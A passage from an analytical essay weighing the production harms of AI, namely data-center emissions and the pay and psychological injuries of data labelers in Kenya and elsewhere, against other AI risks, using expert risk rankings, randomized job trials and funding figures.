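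Clean power is a better reply, because it lets data centers use more electricity without causing more emissions. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and data-center companies' contracts now cover the equivalent of almost half of the sector's electricity use. They have also agreed to buy power from small nuclear reactors, though the first of these won't run until about 2030. The contracts overstate the change somewhat. A wind farm may be far from the data center or produce its power at a different time of day, so the local grid still burns gas or coal to run the servers. Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large US data centers by 2030, and coal to supply nearly half for AI data centers in China. In the European Union, it expects renewables to supply around 70%. Xiao and colleagues calculate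 that better locations, cleaner grids and more efficient operation could together cut the emissions of US AI servers by about 73% compared with the worst case. Policy could therefore keep the harm low even if computing grows quickly, but the market is not on course to do this without it.

The most ambitious reply is that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. In the IEA's 2025 analysis, wide adoption of existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times the emissions of all data centers in its central case. These applications include finding methane leaks, running factories more efficiently and controlling the heating in buildings. The agency adds that "there is currently no momentum" to ensure such adoption, and that other effects could cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars draw passengers away from trains and buses. Many of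 these applications need far less computing than the largest models, so society could probably get much of the benefit without most of the new data centers.

The savings would also come from using AI rather than producing it, and they wouldn't reach everyone whom production harms. For example, making a cement plant in Germany more efficient wouldn't reduce air pollution in Memphis.

### How much of the damage is reversible

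"Reversible" can refer to repairing the damage, compensating the victims or changing course. Environmental harm from AI does quite differently on each.

The damage from carbon dioxide is very hard to reverse. The IPCC's 2013 assessment found that 15% to 40% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years. If every data center switched to clean power tomorrow, the warming from their past emissions would remain. Machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but they are expensive. At an assumed $500 per ton, removing one year of data-center emissions would cost $90 billion, more than two and a half times the damage implied by the EPA's middle figure. Removal also wouldn't bring back species that had died out in the meantime. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article, that the International Energy Agency's latest outlook puts the world on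 course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Warming could still return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades above that level and a peak of 1.7°C.

Changing course is easier, though it becomes harder once companies have built the equipment. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas plants often run for 30 years or more. At an average of 60% of capacity and 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, these plants would emit 32 to 57 million tons a year, or 0.9 to 1.7 billion tons over 30 years. Interrupted Thoughts makes this the main objection to Masley's comparison with other industries, arguing that whatever AI's share of emissions today, its rapid growth favors new fossil-fuel plants while countries are trying to replace them. A government could still close the plants early or let them run only as backup. The owners would resist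 because they would lose money on equipment they had not yet paid off, so undoing a decision that took a company a few months may require a political fight.

Even compensating the families of people who die from air pollution is unusually difficult. Han and colleagues' high estimate is that US data centers will cause about 1,300 early deaths in 2030. If that is right, doctors will not be able to identify those deaths, because each will look like the many deaths from heart attacks and lung disease that would have happened anyway. Families of people who die from a power plant's soot will usually not know that they have a claim, whereas a data worker with a trauma disorder can at least name her employer and bring one.

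## Interviews, surveys and court cases on data work

Data workers usually know who hired them, so a reporter or a court can often trace an injury to a particular job. Finding out how many workers suffer such injuries is much harder, and the premise that production harms are bounded depends on that number. How badly the workers are treated is also disputed, because a job that looks terrible to someone in a rich country may be better than the worker's alternatives.

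### The Kenyan workers who labeled text for OpenAI

Much of the public debate goes back to a TIME investigation from January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) described how about three dozen people in Kenya had labeled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to detect such text. Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, employed the workers. Perrigo interviewed four of them and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

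OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the labelers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Most held the lowest rank and could earn no more than $1.44, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said that labelers earned between $1.46 and $3.74, and that the $12.50 also had to cover other costs, such as infrastructure and supervisors.

The workers and Sama also disagreed about working conditions. Three of the four workers said they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some more than 1,000 words long. Sama put the number at 70. All four said the work had scarred them mentally and that counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful, but Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that it had believed workers could refuse any task without penalty.

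The payslips and contracts are good evidence about pay. The interviews are strong evidence that the work hurt some people, but they don't show how many. The rate could be anywhere from about one in nine, if only the four were affected, to 100%, if everyone on the project felt as they did.

### How many people do data work, and for what pay

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) cites a World Bank estimate that 435 million people earn money through labor platforms, but this includes many other kinds of gig work. Data workers are hard to count partly because many have no employer. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most get small tasks through platforms such as Appen and Microworkers, which treat them as independent "work providers". A total may also count someone who labels images for an hour a week the same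 as someone who does it for 50 hours.

Pay for data work varies widely. *Deep Dive*, a newsletter from AI for Social Impact, reports that the company Mercor manages more than 30,000 contractors and pays them over $2 million a day in total, an average of about $67 each. Scale AI, a data company, commissioned a study of American annotators, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), and reports that 84% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree and that 94% also had other work, studies or caring duties. Scale AI concludes that annotation provides supplemental income, but people who care for relatives may depend heavily on it. By contrast, SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinational companies, describes workers in the Philippines who labeled data for Scale AI and reported earning less than the legal minimum wage, with no health insurance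 or paid leave.

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent figures for Kenya in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. In December 2025 they sent a ten-question survey to a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective, and 134 people answered. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earned $250 a month for a 50-hour week would make about $1.15 an hour, less than OpenAI's labelers had made four years earlier.

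Of the 134 respondents, 89 had to look at graphic content and 60 did so every day. Those who saw more of it didn't earn more. 79 said they had worked directly for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI. Some may have been counting projects they did through a contractor, as the workers at Sama did.

### Whether the harm will grow with demand for data

Wilson and colleagues call the industrial production of data for AI *hyper-datafication*. It consists of collecting and recombining existing material, generating synthetic data with AI systems, and creating material that nobody would need except to train AI. An example of the last is Ego4D, for which 923 people recorded 3,670 hours of video from their own point of view. Wilson and colleagues argue that this growth shifts environmental burdens and labor risks toward poorer countries and insecure workers. They propose a tax on companies'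 data, with some of the revenue going to the workers.

To estimate the environmental impact, they examined about 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. They calculated that storing copies on users' own machines had consumed a little over 2 TWh of electricity. That would have emitted about a million tons of carbon dioxide, less than 1% of what the world's data centers emit in a year. The figure depends on their assumption that one download in ten leads to three months of storage.

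The labor side of the argument matters more for the premise that production harms are bounded. If developers keep needing new human-made material, the number of people who have to read or watch disturbing things could grow with the industry. Synthetic data, which made up about 40% of the text used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 model, could reduce that number, and AI systems may take over much of the worst labeling. Wilson and colleagues surveyed workers only once, so their results can't show whether exposure is rising or falling.

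### How common psychological injury is

Wilson and colleagues asked about exposure but not about illness. They cite studies that found high levels of stress and symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among content moderators, who remove prohibited posts from social media. Moderation and data work overlap, and *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, covers both. But many moderators watch videos of real killings, while OpenAI's labelers in Kenya mostly read text, and the same person may react quite differently to each.

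In December 2024, The Guardian reported on medical evidence from a lawsuit against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and its contractors. According to the report, a psychiatrist had assessed 144 former Facebook moderators who worked at Sama in Nairobi, and had classed 81% of them as having severe PTSD. All 144 had volunteered from among the 185 people who were suing. People who are ill have more reason to sue, so the rate among all moderators was probably lower. If these roughly 117 people were the only severe cases, the rate would be 23% among 500 moderators and 6% among 2,000.

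Interviews can also be skewed, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a reporter's call. The Kenyan survey reached members of a workers' collective, who may be unhappier than other data workers. One of its co-authors, Mophat Okinyi, belongs to Techworker Community Africa. Other biases make injuries look rarer than they are. The most badly affected workers may have left the industry, and some who remain keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs. Perrigo's four interviewees spoke only on condition of anonymity.

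Researchers could measure the rate by starting with an employer's list of everyone who did a job, including those who left. They would give clinical interviews to a random sample from the list and compare them with people who labeled harmless pictures in the same building. Developers and their contractors have the lists, so this would require their cooperation or a court order.

Even if trauma disorders were common among data workers, the harm would be far smaller than extinction. If one in five of 100,000 workers had a trauma disorder, and each of them lost a fifth of a year of healthy life every year, together they would lose 4,000 healthy years annually. If extinction would take 40 years of life from each of the 8 billion people now alive, as Bostrom assumed, a year of this harm is as bad in expectation as a 1-in-80-million chance of extinction. With ten times as many workers, the chance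 would be 1 in 8 million. As with carbon emissions, the premise about stakes holds up well when whole problems are compared.

### Workers' inquiries, lawsuits and a treaty

Data workers have themselves done much to expose these conditions. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes workers who lost their jobs and then turned to legal action and campaigning. They want better conditions and recognition of their skills, and don't object to data work itself. In the Data Workers' Inquiry project, workers investigate their own industry. One contributor, Fasica Gebrekidan, wrote about mental illness and drug dependency among African moderators.

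Ankers Brailsford's *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited* draws on this inquiry and on a 2023 rating of Sama by Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford. Fairwork scores companies out of ten for their pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. The two kinds of research complement each other, because a former colleague can win the trust of people who wouldn't talk to an outsider, and a rating pressures a company to document what it claims. But a workplace can have good policies on paper and still make many people ill, so a rating can't replace a medical study.

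Perrigo's earlier reporting on Facebook moderators in Nairobi led to a lawsuit against Facebook and a successful vote to form a union, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. American workers have sued too, mostly over pay. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025) describes a case against the data company Surge AI, whose workers say it wrongly treated them as independent contractors and demanded unpaid training. The same law firm made similar allegations against Scale AI in 2024. These are allegations, not court findings. A lack of lawsuits wouldn't prove that workers were content, though, since some have had to give up the right to take collective legal action, as SOMO notes of one platform used by Google. SOMO also cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor working on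 Google's Gemini models, had fired workers who complained about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers at Covalen, which provides AI training and other services for Meta, went on strike in Dublin.

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted a convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It is the first binding international standard for such work. Human Rights Watch says it covers online tasks such as data labeling and content moderation. The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained.

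Some protections in the ILO's Convention No. 193 apply to all platform workers, including the self-employed. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, points out that governments must protect workers' health whatever their contracts call them. Workers also gain a right to withdraw from imminent and serious danger. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks this right should protect people from harmful online content. A court might disagree, because trauma often builds up over months and perhaps no single passage would count as an imminent danger.

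The convention does less for pay. Governments must guarantee a minimum wage to platform workers who are employees, but they only have to consider one for the self-employed. The convention also defines a platform as a business that organizes or facilitates work with automated decision-making systems. An outsourcing company that employs people in an office, as Sama did, might fall outside that definition. Like other ILO conventions, it binds only countries that ratify it. BWI's *Mauritius*, from an international union federation, reports that unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their government to ratify it in September 2026. The ILO ran out of time to finish the detailed guidance that was supposed to accompany the convention.

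Other movements do work on harms to data workers, but so far they have won more attention and new rules than measured improvements in pay or health.

### Whether the jobs beat the alternatives

Some people would object that low-paid data work isn't a harm. William MacAskill makes this kind of argument about sweatshops in *Doing Good Better* (2015). He says that factory jobs that look terrible to Western consumers are better for many people in poor countries than the alternatives, such as hard farm labor, scavenging or unemployment, so boycotting the factory's products may hurt the people consumers want to help. Even some opponents of sweatshops accept part of this. *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies* (Blattman and Dercon, 2016) quotes a 2001 statement in which critics called such jobs "generally superior" to informal work such as street vending.

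Workers at Sama said something similar about data work to what MacAskill wrote about factories. In February 2022, Sama canceled its work for OpenAI eight months early. Sama said the reason was that OpenAI had asked for illegal images, while some employees said their managers had blamed bad publicity about Facebook moderation. One labeler recalled that when Sama told them it no longer wanted to expose them to such material, they answered that their families depended on the income. Most of the labelers moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for working with explicit content, and others lost their jobs.

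People who take or keep a job expect it to be better than their other options, but they may be wrong or lack information about the risks. To find out what a job does to people, researchers can randomly choose which applicants get an offer and then follow all of them. Blattman and Dercon did this in Ethiopia with applicants to five businesses: a shoemaker, a textile factory, a water bottler, a vegetable farm and a flower farm. A third of the applicants got a job offer, a third got business training and $300 to help them work for themselves, and a third got nothing.

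Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) ran a similar trial for data work, reported in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. They randomly divided applicants to a ten-day training course at Sama into three groups. One received training and a referral for a job there, one received only training, and a control group received neither. For each trial, the table compares people who got a job offer or referral with the control group.

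| | Data work in Nairobi | Factory and farm jobs in Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole trial | 1,115 applicants | Nearly 1,000 applicants |
| Length of follow-up | About 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Earnings | 37% higher | No clear difference |
| Taking and keeping the job | About half worked at Sama at some point, and 37% still did at the end | 77% quit within a year |
| Health and well-being | Life satisfaction half a point higher on a ten-point scale | Serious health problems in 7.3%, against 4% of the control group |

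The Ethiopian results count against the sweatshop defense. The industrial jobs paid almost a quarter less per hour than informal work, and each extra month in them raised the chance of a serious health problem by about one percentage point. Applicants who received $300 and training earned a third more than the control group after a year, and only 9% of them had industrial jobs, compared with 20% of the control group. Many applicants apparently saw factory work as a way to get through a bad month. That is partly consistent with MacAskill's view, since closing the factories would have taken away a useful safety net.

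The Nairobi trial supports the defense much better. Only about half of the people with a referral ever worked at Sama, so the jobs must have raised those workers' earnings by considerably more than 37%. Women gained the most, earning 60% more than women in the control group. Training alone didn't have this effect, so the benefit came mainly from the job.

But the jobs in the trial were unusually good for data work. Sama's workers labeled and sorted images for clients such as Google and Walmart. Their pay and benefits averaged $301 a month, and they had formal contracts, health care and a pension. Most enrolled several years before the OpenAI project, and Atkin and colleagues don't report any measure of trauma. Sama was also a partner in the study. The results are little evidence about workers who read about child abuse all day, or who label pictures at home for a platform that can suspend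 their accounts.

Evidence from factories applies only partly to data workers. Chemicals and repetitive strain harm people in different ways from disturbing text, so a rise in kidney or breathing problems can't be used to predict a rate of PTSD. Wages relative to local alternatives also differ from place to place, as the two trials show. The more general lesson is that people may accept a risky job because they need money quickly, so their acceptance is weak evidence about the job's effects a year later. Blattman and Dercon thought the factory applicants at least partly understood the health risks. Data workers' understanding of their own risks depends on what employers tell them before they start.

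### When a beneficial job still exploits

Data workers may be exploited even if every one of them gains from the job. A boat owner who demands $50,000 to rescue a drowning swimmer makes her much better off by saving her, yet most people would say that he takes unfair advantage of her. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who analyzes such cases in *Exploitation* (1996), calls this mutually advantageous exploitation.

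A developer in San Francisco has no duty to hire anyone in Nairobi. If the developer may leave a Kenyan worker with nothing, how can it be wrong to offer her $2 an hour, which she prefers to nothing? A common answer is that people can acquire duties by choosing to deal with each other, just as those who choose to have children must take care of them. The developer could also hire her and pay more. Pogge's test for harm likewise compares the offer with a feasible alternative.

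The difference between the $12.50 that OpenAI paid and the $2 or less that workers took home doesn't prove exploitation by itself, since Sama had other costs. One would need to know how much of the gap was profit and what a fair division would be. Some philosophers think a fair wage is whatever a competitive market would produce, so low pay may be fair where many people are looking for work. Others think a fair wage has to be enough to live on decently.

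Cause prioritization can avoid most of this dispute, because it depends on how much good a raise would do, whether or not the workers are already better off than they would be without the job. If a raise would let a labeler send her children to school, it does the same good whether her present wage is exploitative or merely low. MacAskill's argument is a reason not to boycott AI companies over data work, but it is no reason to oppose higher pay or better protection unless many workers would lose their jobs as a result.

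### Whether the harm is reversible

Morina and colleagues' 2014 review of long-term studies found that, on average, 44% of people with PTSD no longer had it after a little over three years without specific treatment. Treatment helps many others. The studies covered survivors of disasters, assaults and wars, so data workers may recover at a different rate. A worker who has to keep reading similar material to pay her rent may recover more slowly.

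*Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2022) followed up with the applicants in the Ethiopian trial after five years and found that the damage to health appeared to have been temporary. Earnings had converged, so the benefits of the $300 grant had faded too. The health finding is somewhat encouraging about other injuries, but most of the workers had left the factories within months, and we can infer little from a brief exposure to chemicals about the effects of four years of labeling violent images.

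The largest well-known compensation payment came in 2020, when Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States. Each was to get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could get more. The average was about $5,000 before legal fees. In Kenya, a former moderator sued Meta and Sama in 2022, but an appeal court didn't rule until September 2024 that such cases against Meta could go ahead. Data workers in poorer countries have the same injuries but often face a foreign defendant, a chain of contractors and a contract that limits their right to sue. They can in principle get compensation, but the process is slow, and this doesn't reduce a developer's duty to repair the harm.

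Companies can change their practices quickly. Sama ended the OpenAI project within weeks, and in January 2023 it announced that it would stop all content moderation. That protected its staff from further exposure, but about 200 people lost their jobs and Facebook gave the work to another contractor. A developer that kept the project and limited each worker's exposure would avoid both the job losses and the transfer of the work.

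### What higher pay would cost

If 100,000 people did data work full time, for 2,000 hours a year each, and developers raised their pay by $3 an hour, the raise would cost $600 million a year (100,000 × 2,000 × $3), or $150 million a quarter. It would triple the income of someone who now earns $250 a month.

AI companies could afford this out of a small part of their revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If these two companies alone paid for the whole raise, it would cost them about 0.6% of their combined revenue, or 5.6% if there were a million workers. However, both companies made operating losses that quarter. Paying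 half of the smaller sum would have increased Anthropic's $567 million loss by about 13%.

The OpenAI project in Kenya was much cheaper. At $12.50 an hour, the original $200,000 in contracts would have bought 16,000 hours of work, so raising the workers' pay by $3 an hour would have cost $48,000. About ten months after the project ended, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion with investors.

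Low cost makes the problem easier to solve, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will solve it. A developer that pays its contractor more can't be sure that the money reaches the workers unless it writes a minimum take-home wage into the contract and checks the payslips. Higher pay could also lead developers to automate the work sooner or move it to a cheaper country, leaving some workers without jobs. Mass layoffs seem unlikely if all the large developers raise pay together, because the cost is such a small share of revenue. A contractor that raises its prices alone is more likely to lose its clients.

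Paying the raise directly would be a poor choice for a donor, because it would cost $6,000 a year per worker, while bednets save a life for around $4,000. But if a $1 million campaign to persuade developers to pay increased the chance of the $600 million raise by one percentage point, it would bring workers an expected $6 million for each year the raise lasted. Nobody has measured whether a campaign could do that, just as nobody has measured how much AI safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. However, donors could tell from the workers' pay within a year or two whether the campaign had succeeded.

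## Expert rankings of AI risks

Footprint estimates and studies of data workers each measure one kind of harm, so to compare production harms with other dangers from AI, researchers can ask experts to rate many risks on the same scale. Alexander Saeri and colleagues did this for 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' ratings and reasons. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025.

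For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks. The experts had to imagine the details of those efforts themselves.

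The scale covered ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, displays the results online in its *Severity likelihood heatmap*, which includes the instruction to use the highest level if several kinds applied. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than 1 million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, devastated a continent's environment, or ended democracy worldwide.

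### Where environmental harm ranks

Environmental harm, as the study defines it, is a harm of producing AI. The table compares the average probability experts gave to catastrophic environmental harm by 2030 with their averages for five other risks.

| Risk | Experts who rated it | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
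| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race to build AI) | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The 17% figure for environmental harm comes from a trade-press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. It is a little less certain than the other figures because the article misreports which risks worried the experts most.

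With mitigations, environmental harm is level with the two highest risks and above misalignment, which many safety researchers consider the central problem of their field. Its place in experts' rankings weakens the argument that AI safety should leave out production harms because experts think they are minor.

Environmental harm ranked lower on the study's other two measures. It was outside the top five for average severity, all of which scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. It was also outside the top five when experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led that ranking, with 26.8% of experts choosing them, while 21.6% chose each of the risks tied for fourth.

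Average severity is a poor guide to scale. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the researchers numbered the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighting each by its probability. A risk that is equally likely to be negligible (1) or catastrophic (5) therefore scores 3, the same as one that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, which for deaths means between 1 and 99. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the first risk's expected death toll is at least 5,000 times the second's.

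### Who gave the ratings

Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any of the 24 risks. An average from such a small group can hide a lot of disagreement. If 30 of them had said 3% and the other four had said 80%, the average would also have been 12%. For competitive dynamics, which twice as many experts rated, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. The interval for environmental harm is probably at least as wide, so the study can't reliably rank that risk above or below misalignment.

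The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and largely different people rated environmental harm and dangerous capabilities. People who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. All 272 experts could vote on their top concerns, so comparing those votes is fairer in that respect, but nearly nine in ten of the experts claimed no expertise on environmental harm.

Experts' views also vary widely by job. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is large, though only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship program. A panel with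 more safety researchers might well have ranked environmental harm lower.

### What the experts may have meant by a catastrophe

Some experts added up many small losses. In written comments, several treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently because they add up to $100 billion over five years, and one thought AI-enabled scams had already passed that level. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each spent a year out of work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall.

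This makes the 12% for environmental harm hard to interpret. At the EPA's middle cost per ton, three years of emissions from the world's data centers cause just over $100 billion of damage. Not all of that is due to AI, and most of it would come after 2030, but an expert who counted it would have to put the probability far above 12%. The answer should probably have been far below 12% if the expert pictured a million deaths or a devastated continent by 2030, since data centers produce so little of the world's emissions. Some experts may have been rating climate change as a whole. One described environmental risk as "already severe without AI", with AI making a significant addition.

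Even so, the ratings weaken the premise that production harms can only be small. Most of the experts who know the subject evidently don't regard environmental harm as trivial, whatever kind of harm they had in mind. The ratings do much less to weaken the premise that an AI catastrophe would dwarf production harms, because people who say this are usually thinking of extinction. The top level of the scale covers everything from 1 million deaths to the death of all 8 billion people, so two risks could each have a 12% chance of "catastrophe" and still differ in scale by a factor of 8,000.

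The five-year horizon further limits the comparison because it leaves out any AI takeover after 2030 and most of the warming that today's emissions will cause.

### Whether mitigation helps more with some risks

The exclusion argument lacks a premise about tractability, which the difference between the two scenarios might seem to supply. Mitigation lowers the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points and from environmental harm by about 5. If experts think the same effort achieves twice as much against dangerous capabilities, that would support the priority claim.

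Saeri and colleagues caution against this reading. Higher risks have more room to fall, and different experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the scenarios can't show what another dollar would achieve.

They note that many frameworks for managing risk, such as those for dams in the United States, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Under such a rule, a government must act on every risk above the limit, so it couldn't neglect environmental harm just because weapons and cyberattacks scored higher.

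### How the threshold can reverse a ranking

Forecasting tournaments have used much higher thresholds. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a catastrophe had to kill at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The typical AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2030 at 0.35%, while the typical "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.01%. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the two groups' typical estimates were about 3% and 0.4%.

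The 2030 estimates are roughly 60 to 2,000 times lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The threshold probably explains much of the gap, but not all. The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, and both of its groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The Delphi experts answered three years later and were specialists in AI risk, who tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters.

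The tournament had no question about deaths from AI's environmental effects, so it can't show how those effects rank against other AI risks. Such a ranking depends on the threshold. In a hypothetical example, risk A, like pollution, is likely to do serious harm but unlikely to grow without limit, while risk B is a disaster that probably won't happen but could get out of control.

| Chance within five years of at least | Risk A | Risk B |
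|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 90% | 15% |
| 1 million deaths | 12% | 8% |
| 100 million deaths | 0.01% | 3% |
| 8 billion deaths | 0% | 1% |

A ranks above B with a threshold of 1 million deaths, as in the Delphi study, but B is 300 times as likely as A to reach a threshold of 100 million. If each outcome is counted at the lowest number of deaths in its range, A causes about 140,000 expected deaths and B about 82 million. Even if B could kill no more than 100 million people, its expected deaths would be more than 20 times A's.

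Environmental harm and weapons may well be related in this way. Data centers seem very unlikely to kill 100 million people by 2030, but a pandemic engineered with AI's help might. This is a judgment about how the two harms work, and the Delphi ratings provide no evidence for it. A ranking that counts only outcomes with at least 100 million deaths also leaves out smaller harms, such as A's 90% chance of killing 10,000 people. People who doubt that tiny chances of vast harm should outweigh everything else have a reason to look at the upper rows as well.

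### Data work in the ratings

None of the 24 risks is about data work. The closest is "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which the experts gave an 11% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Its definition mentions "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers", but only as a result of the widespread use of AI. The comments the researchers published on it are mostly about automation, and none mentions people who label data. PPC Land brings up data labeling in poorer countries when discussing this risk, but the experts' probabilities can't be taken as their judgment of data labeling.

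The severity scale would also have made data work look unimportant. Under physical harm, injuries that kill nobody count as "minor", however many people suffer them. If 20,000 data workers had trauma disorders, the harm would get the same rating as a single severe injury. An expert who saw the harm as a violation of rights could rate it higher.

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each was for dealing with it. They considered AI users and "affected stakeholders" the most vulnerable, and governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible. Data workers don't fit any of the seven groups well. The researchers defined affected stakeholders by the indirect effects of AI "decisions or outputs", which leaves out people harmed by the production of AI. They counted companies that supply data as infrastructure providers,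 the group the experts rated least vulnerable. Few of the experts came from the poorer regions where developers buy much of their data work. Of the 211 whose region is known, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

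## Spending and staffing figures: how neglected each problem is

To test the premise that other movements already address production harms, we need to know how much money goes to those harms and how many people work on them, which severity ratings don't measure. The figures for the environment and for data work are very different.

### Money for the climate

*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world invested just over $2 trillion in cutting emissions and adapting to climate change in 2024, and about $2.06 trillion in 2025. These totals include the full cost of new projects whatever the investor's motive, so they count an electric car that a family bought because it is cheap to run. Households spent $332 billion in 2024 on electric cars, heat pumps, efficient appliances and small solar systems. Climate Policy Initiative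 (2026), which produced the estimates, says the world will need to invest at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, so even current investment may be too small.

Donations are much smaller. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that donors gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion for climate mitigation (efforts to limit warming) in 2024, or about 2.1% of all philanthropy. Foundations gave about $6 billion of that. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the foundation money meant for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe.

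### Money and staff for AI safety

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the charitable grants platform Manifund, lists what each large AI safety funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

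The $1.85 billion is a rough figure. It counts some money twice because funders give through one another. The second-largest entry, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is Manifund's estimate for a program that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. By November, the foundation hadn't published a list of those grants. But the total leaves out government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and whatever AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

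Organizations that work on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. This count leaves out many academics who do similar research under another name, and it probably includes too many people from some broad policy institutes. Qureshi's figure of a few thousand people covers a wider set of challenges from AI.

### Money for data workers

Nobody has published a total for work on data workers' conditions. In November 2024 USAID, the US foreign aid agency, invited researchers to study the subject. Its call for applications, *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in the Global South* (2024), capped budgets at $280,000. The US government froze most foreign aid in January 2025, before applications closed, and later shut the agency down, so the research probably never went ahead.

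*What's Going On With Philanthropy for Workers' Rights* (2021) reports that institutional funders gave $877.64 million to organized labor and labor rights in the United States between 2014 and 2018, about $175 million a year. That money was for labor rights in general and was given before ChatGPT, so very little of it can have helped people who label data in Nairobi. *What Philanthropy Can Do About Workers' Struggles in a Digitalized Global Economy* says that most charitable funders have done little about the effects of digital technology on work, though the Ford Foundation is an exception.

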